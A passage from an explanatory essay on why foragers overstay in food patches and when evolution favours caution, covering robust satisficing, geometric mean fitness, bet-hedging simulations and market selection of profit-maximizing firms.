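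Some foragers do not overstay. Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, gave 52 people and 18 gerbils tasks with a similar structure. The people searched displays for targets that earned them money, and the gerbils poked their noses into spouts for food. In both tasks, the chance of a reward fell the longer the forager stayed. People who spent longer on each display tended to earn less in total, with correlations of about −0.7, but the gerbils showed no such relationship. The gerbils, and the people who did not overstay, responded to falling returns much as the theorem predicts. Any general explanation of long stays therefore has to allow for large differences between foragers facing similar problems.

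### Leaving at random

The theorem gives a single best moment to leave, but animals in identical situations leave at quite different times. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed three experiments to see whether chance in each decision could explain this. Two of the experiments were computer games, in which 39 people collected milk and 29 people collected berries. In the third, eight rats pressed a lever for shrinking amounts of sugar water and could poke their noses into a port to move on. All three groups stayed too long on average, and the standard deviation of an individual's stays in the same type of patch was typically 20–50% of the average stay.

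In Scholey and colleagues' model, the forager's probability of leaving at each moment rises as the current reward falls. It also depends on a fixed bias and on how much weight the forager gives to the reward. The model fitted best when that weight was higher in poor environments and the bias stayed the same. It also correctly predicted that the length of people's stays would vary about equally in rich and poor environments, while the length of rats' stays would vary more in rich ones. In the model, this difference results from the different ways in which the rewards declined in the experiments.

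If the variation came from uncertainty about the task, it should have shrunk with practice. Scholey and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the time in each environment, though the statistical evidence of no change was modest. They suggest that foragers may overharvest because they give too much weight to the reward in front of them. That would make even a forager with perfect information stay too long. The model shows this is possible, but doesn't explain why foragers would err so consistently in that direction.

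Animals may stay too long because leaving too early reduces their intake more than leaving too late, an earlier explanation that Simonelli and colleagues list. If the seed-eating bird leaves after 5 minutes instead of 10, its intake falls by 11%, from 2.5 seeds a minute to 2.2. If it leaves after 15 minutes, its intake falls by only 4%. Suppose the bird can't time its departures accurately, and is equally likely to leave 5 minutes early or 5 minutes late. If it aims for 10 minutes, it averages 2.33 seeds a minute. It does best by aiming for about 12, which gives it 2.37. A bird with such imprecise timing should therefore stay longer on average than the theorem's optimum, even if it cares only about its rate of intake.

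Besides chance, other possible explanations remain for why animals stay too long. Scholey and colleagues list several that researchers have proposed, including a preference for immediate over delayed rewards, reluctance to abandon a patch after investing time in it, and aversion to the risk of moving. More than one of these could affect an animal at once.

### Speed and accuracy in two-choice tasks

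People also take too long over rapid decisions between two options. *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks* (Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes, 2010) uses data from 80 people. Twenty judged the direction of moving dots, and 60 judged whether a display was mostly full of stars or mostly empty. Each block of trials lasted a fixed time, so a slower decision left less time for further decisions. The people knew they should maximize their earnings, but most of those outside the top-scoring 30% took too long.

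Spending longer on a decision is like staying longer in a foraging patch, since each extra moment adds less to the chance of being right. The delay before the next trial is like the journey to the next patch, and a longer delay makes it worth spending more time on each decision. Zacksenhouse and colleagues asked whether people were slow because they were unsure how long the delay was. They compared a min-max chooser, which prepares for the longest delay within a presumed range, with a robust satisficer, which requires a certain rate of reward.

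For all participants combined, the data were about 14 times as likely under the min-max rule as under robust satisficing. This is partly because robust satisficing predicts the slowest decisions at an error rate of about 13.5%, while the min-max rule predicts them at about 17.4%, which is closer to what people did. Both rules fitted far better than simple maximization of the reward rate. But a rule that gave people an extra incentive to be accurate fitted only slightly worse than robust satisficing, so some participants may simply have disliked making mistakes.

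The min-max result is not entirely convincing either. To fit the data, Zacksenhouse and colleagues had to suppose that the middle 60% of participants prepared for delays about twice as long as they estimated, and that the slowest-earning 10% prepared for delays nearly seven times as long. It is hard to believe that people were so unsure about delays of 2 seconds or less after practising the task. Another difficulty is that earlier experiments nearly always used very fast tasks that rewarded hasty decisions, as Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018) note in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*. They slowed the task down so that the best strategy was cautious, and reported results that contrasted with the earlier findings of excessive caution.

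The min-max rule can also explain long stays in patches. The best stay for the seed-eating bird, in minutes, is the square root of the product of 10 and the travel time. If the bird expects a 10-minute flight but prepares for a 20-minute one, it should stay for about 14 minutes instead of 10. This explanation does not depend on a survival threshold or on the journey using energy, so it applies to laboratory tasks where the 2005 model does not.

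### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Nearly all of these theories predict long stays, so finding more long stays will not help much to decide between them. The most distinctive prediction of robust satisficing is that a well-fed animal should leave sooner if the amount of food it needs to survive rises but remains below what either patch is expected to provide.

| Explanation | Effect of raising a well-fed animal's threshold | Effect of practice |
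|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing (2005 model) | Leaves sooner | None, if its estimates stay the same |
| Danger while travelling | Leaves sooner if it treats travel as dangerous | None, if the danger stays the same |
| Learning about patches | None | Errors shrink |
| Random leaving | None | None |
| Min-max caution about travel time | None | Leaves sooner as it becomes surer of the travel time |

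An experimenter could raise an animal's needs by lowering the temperature, as Caraco's group did with juncos. But cold might also change how much energy travel takes, and a hungry animal might leave sooner because it is more willing to accept danger.

A foraging game played by people would be a cleaner test. Zacksenhouse and colleagues suggested a similar test for two-choice tasks, in which people would earn a fixed reward for beating a preset score instead of being paid for each correct answer. A foraging version could use the yields from the earlier example, with an hour left and 30 units deducted for moving. If the player wins a prize for finishing with at least 100 units, the 2005 model predicts staying, but if the target is 200, it predicts moving. A player maximizing the total would move in both cases.

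The experiment would need a second part, because a player who maximizes the chance of winning the prize might also respond to the target. The experimenter could keep the average yields and the target of 100 the same but make the other patch much steadier than the present one. Moving could then give the better chance of winning, and a player who had learned this from practice should move. The 2005 model would still predict staying, because it ignores how much each patch's yield has varied.

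Nobody seems to have done either part. None of the four papers on Technion's list of info-gap research in biology reports an experiment that varies the survival threshold. Garcia and Wikenheiser fed their rats extra chow to keep motivation steady, which is sensible in a study of risk but rules out this comparison. Scholey and colleagues leave the effect of an animal's nutritional state to future research.

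Even if well-fed animals did leave sooner when their needs rose, it would be unclear why selection had produced this behavior. Robust satisficing predicts overstaying when the threshold is low, which is when survival is least at stake. Rare collapses in the food supply could still make the extra robustness worthwhile, but the residence-time studies did not measure how often such collapses happen.

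Overstaying may also persist because it does so little harm. The seed-eating bird loses only 4% of its intake by staying 15 minutes instead of 10, and if it already has plenty of food, the loss may hardly affect how many offspring it raises. Selection would then be slow to remove the habit, whether it came from caution, poor timing or a rule that works well enough in most patches.

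## When selection across generations favours the steadier type

Ben-Haim's theorems concern one animal's chance of surviving until dark. Selection acts on inherited habits over many generations, and a habit that leaves more offspring on average may still die out. This gives some cautious habits an advantage that does not depend on thresholds or on errors in an animal's estimates, so it is a separate argument that caution can beat maximizing an average.

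### How a lineage with a high average can shrink

Suppose that birds inherit a feeding habit, and call all the birds that carry it a lineage. If the number of birds in the lineage changes by a growth factor λ each year, then after t years N₀ birds have become

N₀ × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₜ

The lineage's geometric mean fitness is the constant yearly factor that would have produced the same result:

G = (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₜ)^(1/t)

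If the population grows by a factor of a in good years and b in bad years, and a proportion p of years are good, then G approaches a^p × b^(1 − p) over a long period. When good and bad years are equally common, this is the square root of ab.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Average | Geometric mean | 1,000 birds after 10 good and 10 bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 107 |
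| Steady | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2,594 |

The gambling type has the higher average but shrinks by about 11% a year in the long run. A bad year leaves it with 40% of its birds and a good year doubles them, so one of each, in either order, leaves it with 80% of the birds it started with.

The expected number of gambling birds still grows, from 1,000 to about 38,000 when averaged over every possible sequence of 20 years. But about 90% of that average comes from the 2% of sequences with 15 or more good years. If the two types start with equal numbers, the gambling type is ahead only 13% of the time after 20 years and less than 2% of the time after 100.

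When growth factors are close to 1, a type's long-run fitness is roughly its average growth factor minus half the variance between years, an approximation the geneticist John Gillespie gave in 1973. The gambling type's variance is 0.64, so the approximation gives 1.2 − 0.32 = 0.88, close to the exact figure of 0.89.

### Shared and independent risk

The calculation assumes that all the birds in a lineage have their good and bad years together. If each bird's luck is independent instead, about half of 10,000 gambling birds do well each year and half do badly, so the lineage grows by a factor close to 1.2 every year. The gambling type then beats the steady one, although each bird's odds are the same as before.

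*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) gives a starker example. Each individual chooses once between two actions. One produces three offspring in sunshine and none in rain, and the other does the reverse. Sunshine has a probability of 80%. If each individual has its own weather, the best habit is to bet on sunshine every time, which yields 2.4 offspring on average. If everyone has the same weather, individuals with that habit leave no offspring in the first rainy generation, and their lineage ends. The fastest-growing lineage is one whose members each have an 80% chance of betting on sunshine and a 20% chance of betting on rain. It multiplies by 2.4 in sunshine and 0.6 in rain, so its geometric mean growth is 1.82 per generation.

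A member of that lineage has only 2.04 offspring on average, fewer than if it always chose the option that does best in sunshine. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary selection on individuals produces this behaviour when their risks are correlated, even though it may look like a sacrifice for the group. *The origin of risk aversion* (2014) makes the same distinction in a similar model, where risk aversion evolves if individuals share their reproductive risk and indifference to risk evolves if they do not.

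Independent risk doesn't cancel completely in a finite population. Suppose two animals compete to fill the next generation. One always has one offspring, and the other has two or none with equal probability. The riskier animal's share of the young is two-thirds when it has two and zero when it has none. This averages one-third rather than half, because its larger brood also increases the total number of young. Against 99 steady rivals, its share averages 1/101 instead of 1/100, which is only about 1% smaller.

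Gillespie gave a correction for this case too, in 1974. In a population of N individuals with independent luck, a type's fitness is roughly its average number of offspring minus the variance divided by N. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, combined the two corrections. If m is the average number of offspring, v the total variance and ρ the correlation between the offspring numbers of two individuals of the same type, then

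long-run fitness ≈ m − ρv/2 − (1 − ρ)v/N

Only the first penalty remains when luck is perfectly shared (ρ = 1), and only the second when luck is independent (ρ = 0). In a large population, the steady birds in the table beat the gamblers once ρ exceeds about one-half.

Schreiber applies the formula to years that are equally likely to be wet or dry. A wet-year specialist has a relative fitness of 1.0 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones. A mixed type, which produces three wet-year specialists for every dry-year specialist, averages 0.89 in wet conditions and 0.70 in dry ones. The pure specialist has a slightly higher average across both conditions, 0.80 against 0.79. Selection favours it at every population size if individuals encounter wet and dry conditions independently, but favours the mixed type if they all experience the same conditions. In a population of 500, selection begins to favour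 the mixed type when the correlation between two individuals' conditions reaches about 0.4. In smaller populations, the correlation has to be higher.

### Insurance and bet-hedging

Much of the caution described in the earlier sections raises an animal's average success, so explaining it doesn't require geometric means. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, call such caution "insurance" and reserve "bet-hedging" for habits that raise geometric mean fitness while lowering average fitness.

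One of their examples is a small bird in winter, which needs fat to survive the night but escapes predators more easily if it is light. Suppose each unit of fat adds 2 percentage points to the bird's risk of being caught by a hawk during the winter. Half the birds roost where they need 8 units to survive and half where they need 10, and no bird knows which kind it has. A bird carrying 8 units survives 42% of the time, and one carrying 10 survives 80%. The extra two units are insurance, since they raise average survival.

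Now suppose that one winter in 20 is so harsh that every bird needs 14 units. On average, birds carrying 10 units survive 76% of the time and birds carrying 14 survive 72%. The extra four units lower average survival, but without them the first harsh winter would kill the whole lineage. Carrying them is bet-hedging, and it helps the lineage only because the harsh winter strikes every bird together. If each bird instead had an independent 5% chance of meeting such conditions each winter, the lineage carrying 10 units would do better.

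Haaland and colleagues modelled a trait like body fat, for which too little is much worse than too much, and let its best value vary between generations. They compared the trait value that gave the highest average fitness with the one that gave the highest geometric mean fitness. Most of the shift towards the safer side was insurance, which raises average fitness. Bet-hedging, which raises geometric mean fitness but lowers average fitness, moved the trait at most 27% further from the dangerous side, and only 1.6% further when the variation between generations was greatest.

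The extra shift was so small partly because a lineage can also hedge by having members that differ from one another. Biologists call this diversifying bet-hedging, whereas in conservative bet-hedging every individual avoids risk. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen analysed the classic case, desert annuals, which live for one season and whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year. Suppose a seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, wet and dry years are equally common, and ungerminated seeds all survive in the soil. If every seed germinates, each leaves two seeds on average, but the plant dies out in the first dry year. If only a third germinate, its numbers double in wet years and fall by a third in dry ones. The average yearly growth factor is then only 1.33, but the geometric mean is 1.15, the highest that any germination rate can achieve.

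Robust satisficing could count as insurance or as bet-hedging. If staying at a poorer site makes a bird more likely to survive and so increases its expected number of descendants, the habit is insurance, and a biologist who assumes that birds maximize reproductive value will predict it. The habit needs a bet-hedging explanation, which spans generations, only if staying lowers that expected number.

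### Many decisions in one lifetime

A bird chooses between feeding sites thousands of times in its life. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) asked how such repeated choices affect selection for caution. In their first model, a safe option always yields 1.8, while a variable one yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, averaging 2. An animal makes a certain number of choices and reproduces in proportion to its total yield.

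Their formula gives the geometric mean payoff per choice when all the animals that take the variable option win or lose together:

| Choices before reproducing | Safe option | Variable option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.91 |

A bad draw ruins a whole generation if each animal makes only one choice in its lifetime. When each makes ten, gains and losses mostly cancel out before the animals breed, so selection favours the type with the higher average result.

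Haaland and colleagues got the same result when they simulated populations of up to 5,000 individuals evolving for 2,000 seasons, with 100 runs for each setting. The safe option spread only when each animal made few choices and the animals' luck was strongly correlated. When the correlation was low, the variable option won even if each animal chose only once and about half of those that took it had almost no offspring. When each animal made ten choices, nearly all of them ended up taking the variable option, whatever the correlation.

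A second model added energy reserves and an S-shaped curve relating reserves to fitness, like the one behind the energy budget rule. Animals with low reserves could improve their average fitness by gambling. Selection prevented this only when they made one or perhaps two choices before breeding, and both their reserves and their foraging luck were strongly correlated with those of other animals. Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet-hedging is unlikely to shape everyday foraging. They expect it to matter more for decisions that animals rarely make, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay.

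This makes bet-hedging a poor explanation for long stays in feeding patches, since an animal leaves patches many times before it breeds. But the models assume that an animal can make up for a poor result later, which a bird that starves cannot do. They also assume that luck changes from one choice to the next. If a drought empties all the risky sites for an entire winter, visiting them many times doesn't average out the risk. Avoiding starvation is usually insurance rather than bet-hedging, because it raises a bird's average success. The drought is a better case for bet-hedging, but only if the bird can choose between kinds of site that a drought affects differently, and most of the patch experiments offered no such choice.

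### Small populations and high stakes

Gillespie's second correction implies that selection can favour caution even when individuals' luck is independent and the safe and risky options have the same average payoff. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated this case. Each individual inherits a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life, receiving a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing. The average payoff is always 1, but the variance is 1/χ − 1, so a lower χ means a riskier gamble. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of offspring mutate to a new random χ.

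Dividing the variance by the population size gives the fitness penalty that Gillespie's formula predicts:

| Chance of winning (χ) | Payoff for winning | Penalty with 100 individuals | Penalty with 10,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 0.99% |

If selection ignored risk, χ would drift at random and average 0.5. In 1,000 runs with populations of 100, it averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, indicating a preference for safety. In populations of 5,000 and 10,000, this preference was weak or absent.

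An average of 0.69 is compatible with selection that removes reckless gamblers but barely favours any remaining strategy over another, so it doesn't show that selection favoured the safest life. Extreme gambles carry a severe penalty, but an individual with an even chance of winning loses only 1% compared with one that takes no risk. A population that had lost every strategy below 0.38 and kept all the others equally common would also average 0.69.

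Hintze and colleagues then divided a population of 16,384 into 128 groups of 128. Caution evolved as it had in a small population, even when half of each group moved every generation. They suggest that people's dislike of risk may have evolved this way, because our ancestors are thought to have lived in groups of about 150. But in the simulation, individuals competed only within their own group and migrants swapped places, so a group full of lucky gamblers could not send out more migrants than an unlucky one. If successful groups could expand into their neighbours' territory, a lucky gambler's many offspring would compete in a bigger population, and selection against risk would weaken.

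Lowering the stakes by giving every individual a guaranteed payoff in addition to its winnings also weakened the preference for safety, which faded as the guaranteed payoff grew. A guaranteed payoff of 9 would raise the average from 1 to 10 and cut the variance in relative success to a hundredth of its original value. A well-fed bird choosing between two adequate sites is in much the same position.

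Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, found an even smaller advantage. They started each population with equal numbers of two types, one that always received 10 and one that received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When each individual chose once and reproduced in proportion to its payoff, the cautious type took over in 53–56% of runs, a statistically significant advantage. When individuals made ten choices per lifetime, they could not distinguish the cautious type's advantage from zero.

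Kolodny and Stern, unlike Hintze and colleagues, found no effect of population size between 10 and 1,000 individuals, and they attribute the disagreement to small differences between the simulations. A difference in mutation is one likely cause. The penalty for risk is smaller in a large population, but a large population also takes longer to settle on one type, which gives weak selection more time to act. In Kolodny and Stern's simulations, where no new types appeared, these two effects could roughly cancel. In Hintze and colleagues' simulations, 1% of offspring received a new strategy in every generation, and a penalty of a hundredth of a percent is too small to remove risky strategies as fast as mutation restores them.

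Selection can also favour risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated competition among decision-makers that chose between pairs of gambles and sometimes made mistakes. In each of 10,000 environments, 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed, and the winners were mostly risk-seeking. They did well because they tracked the difference in expected value between the gambles more closely and so chose the worse gamble less often. Fitness in this model depended on average reward, so there was no penalty for a generation in which everyone lost together. This finding doesn't contradict Gillespie's result, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the way a model turns rewards into offspring.

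### When the geometric mean fails to predict survival

Biologists often treat geometric mean fitness as a guide to how likely a lineage is to survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) tested this in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, using simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. In each generation, all individuals shared one of two growth factors, chosen at random. Each individual had a whole number of offspring, so a population could reach zero. In one model, the number of offspring followed a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for random counts, with the growth factor as its average. In the other, each individual had zero, one or two offspring, with a 30% chance of zero.

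In some cases the geometric mean tracked survival well. When Okabe and colleagues held the average growth factor at 1.005 and made growth vary more from year to year, survival fell along with the geometric mean. In another example, individuals could divide their offspring between a rich habitat with occasional disasters and a poorer one without them. Using both habitats gave a higher geometric mean and a higher survival rate than using only one.

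But populations with the same geometric mean could also have quite different prospects. In three cases, the two growth factors were equally likely:

| Case | Growth factors | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| II | 1.00 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| III | 1.20 and 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.775 |

After about 15 generations, the most variable population, case III, was the most likely to have survivors. A slight improvement to case I gave it a higher geometric mean than case III, but it could still be less likely to have survivors.

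All three populations are heading for extinction. One that shrinks by about a fifth every generation will almost certainly die out at about the expected time, while one that occasionally grows may have a run of good years that delays its extinction. Much as in the energy budget rule, variability helps a lineage that is expected to fail.

The ranking can also change over time. Okabe and colleagues used a textbook example of bet-hedging to compare a specialist with a hedger that produced a mixture of types. The specialist had growth factors of 0.6 and 1.0, and the hedger had factors of 0.80 and 0.79. The hedger has the higher geometric mean, 0.795 against 0.775, and survived more often for the first 30 generations, but after 40 generations the specialist did. The difference was so small that confirming it took a million simulated populations, and very few populations survived that long. The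 hedger's expected population had by then fallen to about 0.01 individuals, so at most about one population in 100 could still have existed.

The reversal therefore matters little in practice, but case III shows that the geometric mean can mislead much earlier. The simulations did not cover lineages that grow in the long run or competition between types. For a growing lineage, the geometric mean still gives the long-run growth rate, which decided the contest between the gambling and steady birds.

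Okabe and Yoshimura had proposed another measure in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022). It divides the average logarithm of the growth factor by that logarithm's standard deviation, and it ranks the three cases in the same order as their later survival. The ratio has the same form as Ben-Haim's formula for robustness, (v − R) / σ, with the average logarithm as v and a threshold R of zero, where a lineage neither grows nor shrinks. But σ here measures how much growth actually varies from year to year, while in Ben-Haim's formula it is the animal's estimate of its own error. Calculating the 2022 measure requires a record of good and bad years, which an animal facing Knightian uncertainty does not have.

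### Caution without a threshold

Selection can favour a type that gives up some average success for steadiness when bad luck affects most of its carriers at once and they cannot even it out over many choices before breeding. When individuals' luck is independent, selection favours steadiness only weakly, and mainly in small populations where a single gamble decides much of an individual's reproduction.

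None of this makes the winning type a satisficer, because geometric mean fitness penalizes variation but has no level above which further growth adds no fitness. Suppose a lineage had a threshold and accepted any habit that never reduced its numbers. The steady type, with factors of 1.1 in good years and 1.0 in bad ones, would meet this threshold. A bolder type, with factors of 1.9 and 0.9, would fail it in every bad year, yet its geometric mean is 1.31. After ten good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 bold birds would have become about 214,000, and 1,000 steady birds only 2,594.

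A high geometric mean also doesn't protect a lineage against unknown probabilities, because the mean depends on how often good and bad years occur. The steady type beats the original gambling type, which has growth factors of 2.0 in good years and 0.4 in bad years, only if fewer than about 61% of years are good. Selection can fit a habit to past odds, but if the climate changes so that four in five years are good, the steady type will grow by 8% a year in the long run and the gambling type by 45%.

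## Whether surviving is enough when rivals reproduce faster

Carmel and Ben-Haim see satisficing in evolution as well as in foragers. Darwin noticed that species from elsewhere can take over a region from natives that were doing well there. The natives were good enough to persist but not the best possible. Carmel and Ben-Haim conclude that evolution favours a search for comparative advantage, which they sum up as "don't optimize, just beat the competition".

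They are right that selection can only act on the types that exist. But meeting a requirement is different from beating the competition. Darwin's natives met every requirement for survival until the newcomers arrived. A bird's survival threshold depends on its body and the weather, while the standard for competing rises whenever a better rival appears. If an inherited habit leads some birds to leave more offspring than others, the others will make up a shrinking share of the population even if none of them starves.

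Carmel and Ben-Haim also cite Darwin's observation that similar habitats in the Old and New Worlds have very different inhabitants. They argue that optimization would tend to produce similar animals under similar constraints, while satisficing leaves room for diversity. This is weak evidence, because selection started with different ancestors on each side of the Atlantic, and two populations that each keep improving from different starting points can end up looking quite different.

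### Firms that only need a profit

Economists have had the same argument about firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, held that a firm facing uncertainty cannot simply aim to maximize its profit, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. Firms that make a profit stay in the market, however they came to make it. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick that road.

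Carmel and Ben-Haim cite Alchian in support of satisficing, and his travellers fit their view, since any road with petrol will do. But Alchian also compares the market to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. When conditions change, the firms that happen to be closest to the new optimum grow relative to the others and become the prevailing type. The article therefore supports both sides of the dispute. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists credit it with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximization. Stephen Enke took the second view in 1951, arguing that active competition would in the long run leave only firms that had optimized "almost or completely", by luck or skill (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

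Alchian also warns against using long survival as evidence of a good strategy. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A firm or a family of birds may likewise have outlasted its rivals by luck, without a better strategy.

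### Survival multiplied by reproduction

An example with two types of bird shows what the dispute is about. Cautious birds have a 95% chance of surviving the winter, and intake maximizers have a 90% chance. The maximizers eat more, so they breed better. For every maximizer alive in spring there are 1.40 birds by the next autumn, counting the parent, compared with 1.20 for every cautious bird. The yearly growth factors are

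cautious: 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14

maximizers: 0.90 × 1.40 = 1.26

The cautious birds would pass any reasonable test of being good enough, since they survive better than their rivals and their numbers grow by 14% a year. But the ratio of maximizers to cautious birds rises about sevenfold in 20 years. Suppose the two types start out equal in a wood that holds only 1,000 birds, and that crowding removes both types in proportion to their numbers. The wood will then contain about 120 cautious birds after 20 years and seven after 50.

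Now suppose that one winter in ten is so harsh that only 30% of the maximizers survive it, while the cautious birds survive as well as ever. The maximizers' growth factor in those years is 0.30 × 1.40 = 0.42. The average logarithm of the growth factor, which ranks types in the same order as geometric mean fitness, is then

cautious: ln 1.14 = 0.131

maximizers: 0.9 × ln 1.26 + 0.1 × ln 0.42 = 0.121

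The cautious birds now win in the long run, though slowly. Over 20 years with two harsh winters, their numbers relative to the maximizers rise by only about 22%. In the roughly 39% of 20-year periods with one harsh winter or none, the maximizers end up ahead.

The maximizers still have the higher average growth factor, at 1.18. Because a harsh winter hits all of them together, caution is the better strategy if such winters come more often than about one year in 11. If each maximizer instead faced this risk separately, the risk would have to exceed about one in seven for caution to be better. The cautious birds survive better in every version of the example, but whether they also spread depends on how many more young the maximizers' extra food produces. The studies of patch residence times did not measure that.

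### How slower types can persist

Suboptimal types can last a long time if selection between them is weak. Liang and Brinkman (2022), in *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics*, simulated animals on a grid of 16,384 sites, each with one of five resource levels. Every animal inherited a separate rate of leaving for each level. Its birth rate depended only on the site it occupied, so a leaving habit could spread only by getting animals to good sites and keeping them there. Each run began with 500 animals. The population grew for a set time, then a catastrophe killed animals at random until 500 were left, and the cycle repeated.

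After 20,000 catastrophes, the animals left the three poorest kinds of site at a rate of about 9, close to the maximum of 10, and the richest kind at about 0.5. They left the second-richest kind at an average rate of about 8, but this rate varied widely between animals because staying or leaving there made little difference to success.

When animals were sparse, the growth rate Liang and Brinkman derived for each set of habits predicted which would do best. At intermediate densities, many different habits coexisted for very long periods, and at very high densities the ranking of the most competitive habits reversed. So good-enough habits can survive for a long time, and a biologist who looked only for the single best type would miss much of what survives. But none of these animals had a survival threshold to meet. The variety came from weak selection and crowding, which would protect a slightly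 inferior maximizer just as well as a satisficer.

### Where the cut-off falls

In many species some animals fail to breed at all, so it matters how high the cut-off for breeding is. Suppose that only animals with a score above the cut-off breed, and that all of those breed equally. The score could be the fat an animal has gained or its success in fights. Suppose also that two types of animal have normally distributed scores with an average of 0, and that the standard deviation is 1 for the steady type and 2 for the variable type.

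| Cut-off | Steady type that breeds | Variable type that breeds | Steady type's share of breeders, starting from half |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 23% | 23% |

The variable type has more of both the worst and the best performers. A low cut-off, which removes only the worst, therefore favours the steady type, while a high cut-off, which keeps only the best, favours the variable type. If the young inherit their parents' type and draw new scores, the variable type will outnumber the steady type by about 39 to 1 after three generations of the high cut-off. The variable type would still win if its average were −0.5, because 16% of it would clear the high cut-off, more than twice the proportion of the steady type.

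The pattern resembles the energy budget rule, but the animals don't have to respond to the cut-off. Selection fills the population with gamblers because they leave more offspring.

### Simulations with different rules of reproduction

In a 2017 study in *Scientific Reports*, Kolodny and Stern found a small advantage for caution when animals reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. They also tried several other reproduction rules. Each population again began with equal numbers of cautious animals, which always received 10, and gamblers, which received 5 or 15. Its size stayed constant across generations.

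Under one rule, only a fixed percentage of animals with the highest payoffs reproduced. When that percentage was above 50, the cautious type had the advantage, and when it was below 50, the gamblers did. At exactly 50 neither had an advantage. The first generation of a population of 100 shows why, if half of the 50 gamblers win:

| Animals that breed | Winning gamblers among them | Cautious animals among them | Cautious share of the next generation |
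|---|---|---|---|
| Top 75 | 25 | 50 | 67% |
| Top 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Top 25 | 25 | 0 | 0% |

This result depends on the gamble being symmetrical. Kolodny and Stern tried other gambles with the same average and variance, and the outcome often changed completely. When half the population bred, the gamblers took over in almost every run if they were more likely to win than to lose, and died out in nearly every run if they were more likely to lose. When only the top 20% bred, most gambles favoured the gamblers, but they died out in nearly every run when the gamble yielded 25 a tenth of the time and 8.33 otherwise. In a population of 100 with 50 such gamblers, about five win. They take five of the 20 breeding places and cautious animals take the other 15, so the gamblers' share falls from a half to a quarter in one generation. The average and variance of a habit's yields are therefore not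 enough to predict whether a strict cut-off will favour it.

Other rules let every animal breed but exaggerated or reduced the value of a high payoff. Under one, an animal's reproduction was proportional to its payoff raised to the power z. When z was 1.26, an even chance of 5 or 15 was worth about 4% more than a certain 10. The gamblers took over in all 10,000 runs with populations of 1,000 and in 95.5% of runs with populations of 100. With populations of ten, they took over in only 52.5% of runs, because chance outweighed their advantage.

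Chance can even reverse the expected result. With z at 1.5, Kolodny and Stern simulated a population of 50 in which gamblers had a small chance of receiving 500 and otherwise received 5, while the others always received 10. Gambling produces almost four times as much reproduction on average, yet the gamblers took over in only 27% of runs. Because the two options have the same average payoff, a gambler receives the 500 only about once in 99 tries, so more than three-quarters of the time none of the first 25 gamblers receives it.

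The rule most like the survival threshold in the robust-satisficing model is a payoff cut-off that stays fixed when rivals improve. Kolodny and Stern, in the *Supplementary information* to their study, explain that its outcome is trivial in their model. The cautious type always takes over if its payoff is above the cut-off, because all of its members breed, and disappears in one generation if its payoff is below. Surviving is enough under this rule because an animal gains no offspring from anything it collects beyond the requirement.

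Kolodny and Stern think a fixed cut-off may be a reasonable approximation for species limited more by bad weather, predators or other species than by competition among their own members. There is evidence that female vipers, albatrosses and sticklebacks must reach a certain body condition before they can breed. In red deer and wild turkeys, by contrast, a few males father most of the young, so a male needs to do better than his rivals. Even where body size has a fixed cut-off, an animal's size usually results from dozens to thousands of meals, enough for good and bad luck to largely cancel out.

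The simulations also leave out the main disadvantage of robust satisficing. Both types had the same average payoff, so the results don't show how much food a cautious animal can safely give up. The animals could not change their behaviour when they were hungry or falling behind, either.

### Why profit-maximizing firms can fail

The best case that maximizers die out comes from economics. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that a firm that maximizes its expected profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that don't maximize profit have a chance of lasting forever.

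In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm holds a reserve of capital that rises and falls with its uncertain earnings. It can pay its owners from the reserve at any time, and it fails if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of these payouts, discounted at the interest rate. They count payouts instead of earnings because a firm that maximized its discounted earnings would never pay its owners anything.

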